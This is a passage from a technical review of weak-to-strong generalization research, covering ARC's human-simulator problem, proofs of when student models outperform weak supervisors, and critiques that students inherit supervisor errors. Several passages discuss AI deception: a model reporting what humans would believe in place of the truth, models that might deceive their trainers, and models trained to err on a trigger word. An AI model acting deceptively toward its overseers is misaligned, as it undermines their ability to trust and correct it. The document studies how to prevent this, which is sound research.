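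The obvious method is to train the AI on cases in which people are sure of the answer. Two very different strategies would do perfectly on those cases, so people can't tell from the training labels which one the AI has learned. A *direct translator* finds the answer in the AI's own model of events and puts it into words. A *human simulator* reports what a person looking at the images would believe. If a thief later fools the cameras, the direct translator says that the diamond is gone and the human simulator says that it is safe.

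ARC concludes that this method is insufficient and argues that several ways of collecting richer training data don't solve the problem either. For instance, if experts with better tools label harder cases, the AI can learn to simulate those experts. ARC sees the main difficulty as translating between an AI's model of the world and a person's. If the AI represents events very differently from the way people do, a direct translator might be complicated to learn, while a simulator could reuse what the AI has already learned about people.

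In an earlier post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano writes that people who are optimistic about alignment commonly hope the honest strategy will be simpler. He says he has avoided relying on this hope for fear that the AI would learn the other strategy.

At ARC, one researcher proposes a training method and another looks for any case in which it might fail. One plausible counterexample is enough to reject the method. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI instead measure which strategy real networks learn. They found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors, which counts against the view that models imitate their supervisor by default, at least when the supervisor is a small network. The finding is weaker evidence about human supervisors, whose beliefs a language model has learned to predict from billions of pages. There is also some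 evidence that a model can represent an answer it doesn't give. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and linear probes usually still found the correct answer inside them.

Burns and colleagues accept that their plan depends on unproven assumptions. Some concept such as honesty must be natural enough to future models for weak labels to elicit it, and pretrained models must not already have long-term goals that lead them to deceive their trainers. But they hope to use the method only to align the first model that can do alignment research by itself, and then use that model to work out how to align more capable ones. They suggest that this might mean bridging a gap of at most about four orders of magnitude in effective computation, less than the widest gap in their experiments. On reward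 modelling, however, naive training recovered little of the difference in performance between weak and strong models, even across much smaller gaps in computation. A developer would then have to optimise a model against the resulting reward. Burns and colleagues did not test that step, where Gao and co-workers found that errors in a reward model can do the most damage.

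## When a student provably beats its supervisor

The students in OpenAI's experiments usually outperformed their supervisors, but experiments on particular models can't show when this must happen. Since 2024, theorists have proved that it must happen in several simplified settings. Training pushes the student to reproduce every label, right or wrong, so each proof depends on something that keeps the student from learning the supervisor's errors.

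### Errors the student cannot express

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) studies students that predict a number, such as the solubility of a molecule. Pretraining fixes how the student represents each molecule, and fine-tuning adjusts only the last layer, which turns this representation into a prediction. The student's class is the set of functions that fine-tuning could produce. The theorem assumes that this class contains the true function and is convex, which means any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. The linear functions of a fixed representation form a convex class.

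A model's error is its average squared difference from the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and its supervisor's. If training finds the function in the class with the smallest misfit, then

$$\text{student error} \le \text{supervisor error} - \text{misfit}.$$

Suppose there are only two inputs, so that a pair of numbers describes each model, and error is the sum of the squared differences on both. The student's representation forces it to predict 0 for the second input, so its class is the horizontal axis of the plane. The truth is (1, 0) and the supervisor predicts (3, 2), so the supervisor's error is 8. Training on the supervisor's labels takes the student to (3, 0), the point on the axis nearest to the supervisor. The student's error is 4, and the misfit is also 4. Training has removed the vertical part of the supervisor's error because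 the student cannot express it. The error along the axis remains, and more labels from the same supervisor would not reduce it.

To prove the bound in general, write $g$ for the truth, $w$ for the supervisor and $s$ for the student, and expand the supervisor's squared error:

$$\|w-g\|^2 = \|s-g\|^2 + \|w-s\|^2 + 2\langle w-s,\; s-g\rangle.$$

The bound follows if the last term is not negative. Because the class is convex, it contains every point on the straight line from $s$ to $g$. Moving a small fraction $t$ of the way along that line changes the squared distance from $w$ by

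$$-2t\,\langle w-s,\; g-s\rangle + t^2\,\|g-s\|^2.$$

This change cannot be negative, because $s$ is the closest point to $w$ in the class. For very small $t$ the first term dominates, so $\langle w-s, g-s\rangle$ must be zero or negative, which makes the last term of the expansion zero or positive. If the class consists of all linear functions, the line also continues past $s$ in the other direction, so that last term is exactly zero and the gain equals the misfit, as in the example.

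Both assumptions matter. If the truth were (1, 2), the student could not match the supervisor's correct answer on the second input. The misfit would still be 4, but the student's error would be 8 and the supervisor's only 4. If instead the truth were still (1, 0) but the class contained only (1, 0) and (5, 2), the class would not be convex. Training would choose (5, 2) over the truth because it is closer to the supervisor, and the student's error would be 20.

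Training reduces the misfit between student and supervisor as far as the student's model class allows, and the larger the misfit that remains, the larger the student's gain. A student flexible enough to copy its supervisor exactly has no misfit and no gain. The ideal student in this theory therefore has a representation that can easily express the truth but cannot express the supervisor's mistakes, and size alone guarantees neither property.

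Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for students that can only approximate the truth and train on only $n$ labels. If $\varepsilon$ is the smallest error the student's class can achieve, the bound gains a term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and sampling terms that shrink as $n^{-1/4}$, so cutting the sampling terms to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many labels.

In Charikar and colleagues' tests on artificial data, the gain almost exactly equalled the misfit. The theorem predicts this for linear last layers, so real data provide a better test. For their tests on real data, they used a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules as the student and much smaller two-layer networks as supervisors. They list results for eight supervisors of different sizes on a dataset of how readily compounds dissolve in fat. The student with the lowest value of supervisor error minus misfit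 also had the lowest true error. But each student's true error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than its own value of supervisor error minus misfit, so the extra terms were not negligible.

The misfit is easy to misread because it measures how much the student changed the supervisor's answers, and the change is an improvement only if the student's class comes close to the truth. When the two models swapped roles, so that the supervisor had the better representation, the misfit matched the student's *loss* of accuracy. The same happened when both networks had little pretraining data, because the smaller one then learned the better representation.

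### From numbers to probabilities

A classifier outputs probabilities, and researchers usually measure its error by a KL divergence instead of a squared distance. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, and Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, independently proved the corresponding bound:

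$$\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, s) \le \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, w) - \mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, w),$$

where each term is an average over inputs. The class must again be convex and contain the truth, and the student must minimise the last term. Standard training instead minimises $\mathrm{KL}(w \,\|\, s)$, with the supervisor's probabilities first.

Suppose the student represents two wordings of a question identically, so it must give both the same probability of "yes". The true probability is 0.8, and the supervisor gives 0.9 for one wording and 0.3 for the other. The student that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, w)$ gives 0.66 for both. The average divergence from the truth falls from 0.289 for the supervisor to 0.046 for the student, and this drop of 0.243 exactly equals the misfit. Standard training would give 0.60, with a divergence of 0.092, which also improves on the supervisor but is not covered by this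 theorem. In tests on artificial data, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* found that the gain roughly equalled the misfit in both directions.

Yao and colleagues argue that the reversed divergence suits weak supervisors because it makes the student concentrate on answers to which the supervisor gives a high probability, whereas the standard direction also makes the student match the supervisor's small probabilities, which are unreliable. They report better results with the reversed form in most of their experiments. They also prove that the student's error can be lower than the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the divergence between them, so a student that agrees closely with a poor supervisor must also be poor.

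Ordinary classifiers don't meet the convexity condition. Their last layer turns a weighted sum of features into a probability with an S-shaped curve, and the average of two such curves is generally not a curve of the same kind. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of $k$ last layers on the same representation, which adds a term to the bound that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$. They used $k = 100$ in most experiments.

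When the smallest GPT-2 model supervised three larger ones, larger students had greater misfit and lower error on new examples on all four language datasets. However, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. Even students trained on correct labels had substantial errors, so the truth lay outside their class. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju measured errors against the predictions of the best such student instead of the truth, the gain and the misfit agreed more closely. They left out a dataset of human preferences because no model in earlier tests on it seemed to do better than guessing, so they did not test the bound on the kind of data that reward models use.

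Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, avoid both assumptions about the class by averaging over training runs. A supervisor trained on a different sample would have made somewhat different mistakes. For any given student, consider all the supervisors that could have produced it, and let $\delta$ be the typical distance between the student's prediction and the average of theirs. For squared error, the result is

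$$\text{student error} \le \text{supervisor error} - \text{misfit} + 2\delta\sqrt{\text{student error}},$$

where the errors and the misfit are averages over inputs and training runs.

Suppose the true value is 10 and three equally likely supervisors would predict 9, 12 and 15. Their average squared error is 10. A student that predicts 12 whichever supervisor trained it has $\delta = 0$, a squared error of 4 and an average misfit of 6. The student removes the variation between supervisors but is still wrong by 2, because their average prediction is also 12.

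A real student learns from one supervisor, and nobody can compute the average over all possible supervisors. Xu and colleagues say that averaging several trained supervisors could approximate it. They also give a regression example in which a sufficiently large student approaches the average by itself while the misfit stays above zero. Whether $\delta$ is small for language models remains an empirical question. The bound concerns an average over runs, so a particular student may still do worse than the supervisor that trained it.

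### Errors that similar examples contradict

A large network can fit almost any pattern of errors, so the misfit argument alone cannot explain why it would avoid its supervisor's errors. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) instead examines how the wrongly labelled examples relate to the others. In this analysis, a supervisor can be as simple as a rule that labels any film review containing "incredible" as favourable and any containing "horrible" as unfavourable, and leaves all other reviews unlabelled.

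A student trained on labels from such rules can improve on the rules in two ways. In pseudolabel correction, the student is more accurate than the rules on the reviews they label. In coverage expansion, it also does well on reviews they leave unlabelled. A student that only counts words may do neither, because it can fit the labels perfectly by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible". A student that uses a pretrained representation of whole sentences improves on the rules in both ways.

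Earlier theories did not account for these effects. Suppose the rules label 30% of reviews and get 20% of those wrong. One earlier bound, in the symmetric case that Lang and colleagues analyse, allows the student an error rate of $4 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ on the labelled reviews and 100% on the rest, or 89% overall, which is worse than flipping a coin. Other theories treat wrong labels as random noise, but a rule makes the same mistake every time it labels the same review. A third approach came closer, but it requires labels for at least two thirds of the examples and a student whose answers never change between similar inputs.

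The new argument relies on a property called expansion. Each example has a neighbourhood of similar ones, such as all the fluent paraphrases of a text. Expansion with factor $c$ means that if a group contains a share $u$ of the wrongly labelled examples, its neighbours include at least a share $cu$ of the correctly labelled ones. The full definition requires this only for groups above a certain size.

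Suppose 1,000 reviews are all favourable and the supervisor mislabels 200 of them. For simplicity, assume that the student gives neighbouring reviews the same label, and let $c = 0.5$. A student that copies all 200 mistakes must then also mislabel at least half of the other 800 reviews, so it disagrees with at least 400 of its training labels. A student that calls every review favourable disagrees with only 200. Training on the weak labels therefore favours the correct answer. If the student copies only a share $u$ of the mistakes, it disagrees with at least

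$$200(1-u) + 400u = 200 + 200u$$

labels, so partial copying does not pay either.

With $c = 0.2$, a student that copies every mistake might disagree with only 160 labels, and so fit them better than a student that is always right. The argument works in this example only if $c$ is above 0.25, the ratio of wrong to correct labels. It fails for mistakes that form an isolated cluster, such as sarcastic reviews that resemble one another and little else.

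Because no real model treats all similar inputs alike, Lang and colleagues require only that the student usually gives an example and a random neighbour the same label. If the two labels differ 1% of the time on average, then for at least 90% of examples no more than a tenth of the neighbours get a different label. The theorems also need expansion only for groups of examples that a model in the student's class could get wrong together, so the condition can be checked on a finite sample. They report evidence that the condition holds on real data but describe their experiments as limited in scope.

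Shin and co-workers propose a related condition, that some examples contain both an easy pattern the supervisor can use and a hard pattern only the student can use. A review might contain the word "incredible" as well as subtler signs of praise. The supervisor labels it correctly because of the word, and the student can learn that the subtler signs go with the same label. It can then recognise them in reviews without the word. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) summarises the improvement as depending on how often both patterns occur together. If they never do, the student can learn nothing about the hard pattern from the supervisor's labels.

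### Errors that training smooths away

Even a student that could copy its supervisor perfectly may not do so if training favours strong, simple patterns over weak, irregular ones. Medvedev and co-workers showed this for random-feature networks, which have a first layer of random, fixed weights and a trainable last layer. A network's strength here is its width, the number of units in the first layer. The supervisor makes mistakes only because it is narrow. The student is wide enough to reproduce the supervisor exactly.

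Suppose the truth has an average square of 1 and the supervisor's output is 0.9 times the truth plus a spurious part with an average square of 0.09. The supervisor's squared error is $0.1^2 + 0.09 = 0.10$. The factor of 0.9 follows from this error, because a supervisor that makes the best use of its width and has an error of $L$ always outputs $1-L$ times the truth. The student starts at zero and, after training for time $t$, has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\psi t}$ of a pattern of strength $\psi$. Let the truth have strength 1 and the spurious part strength 0.01.

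| Training time | Share of the truth in the student's output | Share of the spurious part learned | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 1% | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 8% | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 63% | 0.046 |
| Unlimited | 0.90 | 100% | 0.10 |

A student has about a ninth of its supervisor's error if its training stops at the right time, but it copies the supervisor if training never stops. OpenAI's students similarly became more accurate at first and then less accurate as training on weak labels continued.

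Stopping at the right time cannot restore the missing tenth of the truth, so the student's error in this example never falls below $0.1^2$, or 0.01. Medvedev and co-workers proved that the student's error in their networks is likewise at least the square of the supervisor's. Oliveira and Paquette show that a student can achieve this rate, up to a constant factor. A supervisor error of 1% would allow a student error on the order of 0.01%. The student would then recover 99% of the gap between its supervisor and a perfect model, whereas naive training recovered about 10% of the gap on reward modelling.

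This result applies to a favourable case, in which the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and the true function is a single spherical harmonic, the equivalent on a sphere of a pure musical tone. The supervisor must also be wide enough to learn a function of that complexity. If the true function mixes several harmonics, they may need different stopping times, and the improvement can be smaller than quadratic. Oliveira and Paquette prove their results for formulas that approximate the networks' errors. They assume that the real errors follow these formulas for large inputs, and their simulations match closely. Their stopping time also depends on the complexity of the true function and on the supervisor's error, which a developer without correct labels does not know.

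Regularisation, which penalises large weights, can have the same effect as stopping early. In ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1, a student learns a fraction $\psi/(\psi + 0.1)$ of a pattern of strength $\psi$. In the example above, it would learn 91% of the supervisor's true part and 9% of the spurious part, and its error would be 0.034. Moniri and Hassani analyse such linear students and find that they can outperform a supervisor trained with too little regularisation by compensating for it. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting a poor choice in the supervisor's training, and regularising the supervisor better could have achieved that part without a student.

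All these students have some advantage over their supervisors, but *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves that a student can outperform its supervisor without one. The supervisor and student are linear models with the same features and training rule, which uses no penalty or early stopping. The supervisor learns from noisy but otherwise correct labels, and the student learns from the supervisor's predictions on $m$ new inputs.

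Training the student on a limited number of inputs can filter out the supervisor's errors. If each model has 100 adjustable weights and the student sees 40 inputs, the labels determine only 40 combinations of the weights, and the training rule sets the other 60 to zero. Inputs vary most along a few directions, so a small sample tends to capture those first. If the truth lies mostly along them and the supervisor's noise lies elsewhere, the student keeps more of the truth than of the noise. The student loses the truth as well if it has too few labels, and it becomes an exact copy of the supervisor if it has 100 or more, because the labels then determine every weight.

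The student therefore beats its supervisor only for some values of $m$. Depending on the noise and on how quickly the directions weaken, these values can form a single interval, include every number below the number of weights, or form two separate intervals. In a second model, where the student has more random features than its supervisor, the student beats its supervisor only within a bounded range of the number of labels when labels are scarcer than features. If features are scarcer, it does so only above a certain width, and extra labels then help.

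Adding more labels therefore cancels out only random errors. A trained supervisor is a fixed function, and with enough examples the student eventually learns that function, including its mistakes. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and co-workers, in which adding more examples labelled by the weaker model eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger.

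### Features the student already has

Other theorems start from the difference between the two models' internal representations. Wu and Sahai study linear classifiers whose features follow normal distributions, with better features for the student than for its supervisor. They find that as the problem grows, the student's accuracy approaches either chance or 100%, depending on the conditions. Near the boundary between these two outcomes, a small change in conditions could greatly change the student's accuracy, so success in one experiment might not predict success in a slightly harder one.

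Dong and co-workers use intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in a model's representation that matter for a task, to explain why a student benefits from having different features than its supervisor. The supervisor's training sample introduces random errors along the directions the supervisor uses. The student inherits those errors along directions that both models use and reduces them along the others, because errors that its features cannot represent act like noise in its labels. In ordinary regression, fitting $d$ weights to $N$ noisy labels leaves about $d/N$ of the noise. With 50 relevant directions and 5,000 labels, about 1% of the errors along unshared directions would remain. More labels would not reduce the errors along shared directions, just as they could not reduce the horizontal error in the plane.

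Having different features from its supervisor helps a student only if the student's features suit the task. Xue and co-workers describe the useful difference as directions that the student represents well and the supervisor represents poorly. Two models with the same pretraining data and similar designs may have few such directions, even if one is much larger.

These analyses keep the student's representation fixed, whereas developers usually fine-tune the whole network. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves a result for training that changes the representation. It models a reward as a sum of functions, one for each task, each depending on a single direction in a space of $d$ dimensions. In pretraining, the student has learned a smaller subspace of $s$ dimensions that contains the right direction for the task, but it has not learned the direction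 itself. The supervisor is a specialist whose units already point almost exactly in that direction.

The student generates inputs that lie almost entirely in the relevant subspace, and the supervisor scores them. Awano and Suzuki show that about $s^{3/2}$ examples, regardless of $d$, are then enough to turn a substantial share of the student's units for that task towards the right direction, ignoring constants and logarithms. If $d$ is 10,000 and $s$ is 100, that is about 1,000 examples. For a reward with an information exponent of 4 (their measure of difficulty), their method for training the supervisor from correct rewards needs about ten billion by the same rough count. This difference gives elicitation a precise meaning, because pretraining has already narrowed the search to the relevant subspace and the weak labels only have to help the student find the right direction within it.

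The theorem proves that the student learns from far fewer examples and keeps its other abilities. It does not prove that the student becomes better than its supervisor at the task, because the accuracy it guarantees for the student's direction is never better than the supervisor's own. It also requires a rather good supervisor, whose errors must be no larger than about $1/\sqrt{s}$, or 0.1 in this example.

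Awano and Suzuki contrast this with standard fine-tuning, which in their model makes the student forget tasks whose directions resemble that of the task it is learning. But their standard fine-tuning uses inputs from the whole space as well as correct rewards. The narrower choice of inputs in training with weak labels could therefore account for the difference, so the contrast does not show that weak labels preserve abilities better than correct ones.

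### What developers can measure

Developers can compute the misfit for any pair of language models from unlabelled prompts, since it only compares two sets of predictions. With access to the models' internal states, they can also estimate how much their representations overlap. They can train several supervisors on different samples to see which errors vary between them. They also control the number of weak labels, the strength of regularisation and the length of training.

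Developers need correct answers to find out whether any of this produces a gain. They also need them to estimate the strong ceiling, which shows how closely the student can approach the truth. To check expansion for pseudolabel correction, they must know which weak labels are wrong. Measuring the supervisor's error also requires a test with correct answers, and a developer who has such a test can measure the student on it directly.

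Developers can check the conditions of these theorems on tasks that people can judge, but none of the theorems shows that they will hold on harder tasks that nobody can judge, where weak supervision would matter most.

| Setting | Main assumption | How errors disappear | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex student class | The class contains the truth | The student cannot express them | At least the misfit |
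| Average over training runs | The student is close to the average of its possible supervisors | Differences between supervisors cancel | At least the misfit minus a remainder, which vanishes if the student equals that average |
| Expansion | Wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, and the student usually treats neighbours alike | Copying them would contradict nearby correct labels | Depends on expansion and robustness; complete correction in the simplest case |
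| Overlap of easy and hard patterns | Enough examples contain both | The student learns hard patterns from labels based on easy ones | Depends on how often both occur together |
| Ridge regression | The supervisor has too little regularisation | The student's penalty shrinks weak patterns | Depends on both penalties and on the truth |
| Random features with early stopping | The student learns the truth faster than the errors and stops at the right time | Training ends before the student learns them | At best, the student's error is about the square of the supervisor's |
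| Equal models without regularisation | The number of weak labels lies in the right range | The labels do not determine all of the supervisor's weights | Positive within the range, and zero once the student can copy the supervisor |
| Different representations | The student represents the task well, and some errors lie outside its features | They act like noise and average out | Errors outside the shared directions shrink with more labels |
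| Feature elicitation | Pretraining has found a small subspace that contains the right direction | The student searches only within that subspace | Far fewer examples, but no proven gain in accuracy over the supervisor |

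## The case that students inherit their supervisor's blind spots

The theorems in the previous section rely on safeguards against a student copying its supervisor's errors. Other researchers argue that ordinary training often lacks these safeguards. If they are right, a student does worst where its supervisor is systematically wrong, and more labels from the same supervisor won't help.

### Teaching a style without the mistakes

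In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) had small models teach larger ones to talk like pirates. One supervisor, Falcon-7B, was told to answer questions as a pirate would. Asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, it replied in pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Falcon's replies, it learned the style but became less capable. Before the training, it listed rhymes when asked for words that rhyme with "instruct". Afterward, it gave none and told the user to come up with some.

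Their theory treats the strong model as a mixture of concepts, or ways of answering, such as personas. The strong model can already use the right concept but rarely does, while its supervisor always uses it but makes mistakes. Ideally, the strong model would learn from its supervisor only which concept to use.

In the mathematical version, each concept is a linear function described by a vector. Suppose the right concept is (1, 0, 0) and the strong model's usual concept is (0, 1, 0). The strong model uses the right concept 10% of the time, so its average is (0.1, 0.9, 0). The supervisor's vector is (0.6, 0, 0.8), where the third number represents mistakes that belong to neither concept. Measured by squared distance from the right concept, the strong model's error is 1.62 and the supervisor's is 0.80.

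Naive fine-tuning moves the student in a straight line from the strong model's average towards the supervisor. The error falls to 0.69 about three quarters of the way, then rises to 0.80 at the end. Somerstep and colleagues prove that a biased supervisor always leaves some error, however many labels it provides.

This is consistent with the misfit bound, which assumes the student cannot express some of its supervisor's errors. If fine-tuning could produce only mixtures of the two concepts, the student closest to the supervisor would be (0.8, 0.2, 0), with an error of just 0.08. The disagreement is therefore about what fine-tuning allows a student to express. A large network that learns to write whole responses can reproduce its supervisor's false statements word for word.

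Somerstep and colleagues propose refining the labels before training. They put several of the supervisor's answers in the strong model's prompt as examples, ask it a new question, and later fine-tune it on its answers. Prompted this way, GPT-3.5 Turbo named Paul Newman, still in pirate style. In the theory, the strong model infers the concept from the examples and then answers from its own knowledge. In the vector example, the supervisor's squared distance is 0.80 from the right concept and 2.0 from the wrong one, so each example on average makes the right concept more probable. The theorem's bound on the wrong concepts' share of the refined answers falls exponentially with the number of examples. A supervisor that overlaps half as much with the right concept needs about four times as many examples for the same guarantee.

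The theorem assumes that the strong model already contains the right concept and that the supervisor's mistakes don't resemble a different concept. The second assumption means the theorem doesn't cover a serious kind of bias. If a supervisor's answers to political questions all lean the same way, the strong model may learn the slant as part of the requested style and reproduce it more skilfully than the supervisor.

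The table shows GPT-4o mini's scores after training with each of three methods, averaged over four supervisors. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 10 for content and for pirate style, on 100-question versions of two benchmarks.

| Training method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined labels | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
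| The supervisor's and the student's own answers together | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

Refinement gave the best balance, though on AlpacaEval it transferred less of the style than bootstrapping did. The method in the last row is a substitute for OpenAI's confidence loss, which the researchers could not use because they had no access to the model's weights. Their results therefore don't show how well the confidence loss itself would have worked.

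Somerstep and colleagues also tested mathematics, using supervisors fine-tuned on correct solutions. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on these supervisors' answers often made it substantially worse, whereas training it on refined answers improved it. GPT-4o mini gained little even from refined answers. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student outperforms the same model without weak supervision, whereas Burns and colleagues mainly compared students with their supervisors. The stricter test makes sense for mathematics, which the strong model can already do. It makes less sense for behaviour that the untrained model doesn't show, such as a new persona, where a student can improve on both models by combining the supervisor's style with the strong model's knowledge.

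### What refinement leaves behind

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (August 2025), Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues ask whether refinement is the best possible method. Their standard is consistency, meaning that the student must approach the correct answer as the data grows without limit. They find that neither naive training nor refinement is consistent under a more general version of the concept theory.

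Refinement fails because the strong model sometimes infers the wrong concept from its prompt. If this happens 10% of the time, a tenth of the refined labels use the wrong concept, and producing more labels in the same way would not change that share. Putting more examples in each prompt reduces the share, as the 2024 theorem predicts, but any fixed number of examples generally leaves some error.

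They show that a different procedure is consistent. It separates the outputs of both the strong model and the supervisor into concepts, then matches each of the supervisor's concepts to the most similar one in the strong model. It then combines the strong model's versions of these concepts in the proportions the supervisor uses. The matching is correct only if the supervisor's version of each concept is closer to its true counterpart than to any other. In a test with personas, they grouped the strong model's outputs into clusters and fine-tuned the model on the cluster most similar to the supervisor's answers. The strong model learned the persona without losing accuracy. They describe the procedure as idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, where the concepts are much harder to identify.

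On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from direct training on weak labels. Refinement worked better, but not as well as training on answers from a more capable model. Somerstep and colleagues present this as evidence of the predicted gap. However, the student may also learn new methods from the more capable model's answers, in which case part of the gap is unrelated to identifying concepts. Supporters of refinement can reply that an inconsistent method is still useful if the remaining error is small, and the theorem does not show that it is large.

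### Inheriting misplaced confidence

A student can also learn how confident to be from its supervisor. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. The calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, claim that for yes-or-no questions the calibration errors of student and supervisor differ by at most

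$$\sqrt{1-e^{-D}},$$

where $D$ is the average KL divergence between the supervisor's and the student's probabilities. At $D = 0.01$, the limit is 0.10. If the supervisor's calibration error is 0.25, the student's would then be at least 0.15. Yao and colleagues conclude that developers should avoid badly calibrated supervisors, especially if the student imitates them closely.

However, the bound does not always hold under this definition of calibration error. Suppose the answer to half of the questions is "yes", and the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 50% every time. The supervisor is perfectly calibrated but useless. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 51% when the answer is "yes" and 49% when it is "no". The divergence is only 0.0002, so the formula allows a calibration error of at most 0.014. The student's calibration error is 0.49, because the answer is always "yes"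 when it gives 51% and never "yes" when it gives 49%. The bound does hold if calibration error is replaced by the average gap, across individual questions, between each model's probability and the true probability.

Yao and colleagues also prove the square-root bound from the previous section, but the same example shows a limit on what it implies. The student's divergence from the truth is 0.67, barely below the supervisor's 0.69. But if each model's answer is the one it gives the higher probability, the student is right every time and the supervisor does no better than chance. A student can therefore stay close to its supervisor's probabilities and still be far more accurate, and Burns and colleagues measured accuracy on most tasks.

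In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models on harmlessness preferences, Yao and colleagues found that better supervisors generally produced more accurate students, but larger students tended to be worse calibrated. For a given student, calibration error first fell and then rose as the supervisors became more capable.

### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

A student's confident error is particularly hard to catch if the supervisor has no clear opinion on the question. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measured how often this happened when a Llama model with 3 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion. They used two datasets of paired responses in which people had judged which response was safer or less harmful. For each pair, they used the probabilities a model gave to the two responses to score it from 0 to 1, where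 1 meant a strong preference for the response people chose. They counted a blind-spot error when the student scored below 0.25 and the supervisor scored between 0.25 and 0.75.

Each model was trained by either supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to write the preferred responses, or reinforcement learning. The table shows what share of the student's errors were blind-spot errors.

| Supervisor's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
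|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

Osooli and colleagues found that these shares rose with the variance of the student's scores. The rank correlation over the eight settings was 0.93, or 0.89 without the extreme case of 45.7%. In the abstract on Microsoft's website, they call this variance the "strongest empirical predictor of deception", but in the full paper they describe the correlations as exploratory. Some correlation is expected, because a student whose scores all stay near 0.5 can't make confident errors. Variance also doesn't fully explain the shares, since on HH-RLHF the setting with the most blind-spot errors did not have the highest variance.

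The study is weak evidence about what students inherit, because the students hardly learned the task. In every setting, they were wrong on 47% to 56% of the 5,000 test pairs, about as often as guessing would be. In one supplementary table, the test scores of the student in the extreme case also have a standard deviation of 0.117, which is too small for the number of confident errors the paper reports. A defender of weak supervision could fairly say that the experiment shows failed training, not a hidden drawback of successful training. The measurement could still be useful for better students, since it requires only a test set with reliable labels, not a strong ceiling.

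### The most accurate supervisor may not be the best

If students inherit only some errors, developers should choose supervisors by the errors that reach the student. Li and Cai (2026) work this out in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. In the two-input example from the previous section, the truth is (1, 0) and the student can only predict 0 for the second input. Suppose one supervisor predicts (1, 3), with a total squared error of 9, and another predicts (3, 0), with an error of 4. The first supervisor is less accurate, but its student learns (1, 0), which is correct. The second supervisor's student learns (3, 0) and inherits the whole error.

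Combining supervisors according to their accuracy has the same problem. The combined supervisors' own error is lowest with weights of about 31% on the first and 69% on the second. A student trained on this combination has an error of 1.9, although training on the first supervisor alone would reduce it to zero. Li and Cai prove that weighting by the supervisors' own errors can add arbitrarily more to the student's unavoidable error than the best weighting does.

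Nobody can find the best weights from unlabelled data alone. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs and the same predictions from two supervisors and their students, but different correct labels. Training on the first supervisor's labels increases the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one situation and reduces it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. Without correct labels, any method for deciding whether the training helped will be wrong at least half the time in one of the situations. Disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ, but not which errors they share.

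Li and Cai therefore propose using a small number of correct labels, which they call anchors. Developers train a candidate student on each supervisor's labels and use the anchors to estimate how the candidates' differences relate to the truth. They then choose the weights with the lowest estimated student error. With five supervisors, developers have at most four unknown quantities to estimate, however large the student's representation is. Knowing exactly how the supervisors were trained can reduce the number further.

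This result also supports the case for weak supervision, because it shows that even a very inaccurate supervisor can be a good teacher if the student filters out its errors. But the theory covers only linear students and squared error. Fine-tuning a whole language model on a mixture of labels differs from averaging models trained on each set separately, so developers would have to test whether the rule still works. They would also need correct answers to some questions like those the supervisors get wrong.

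### When a second goal competes with weak labels

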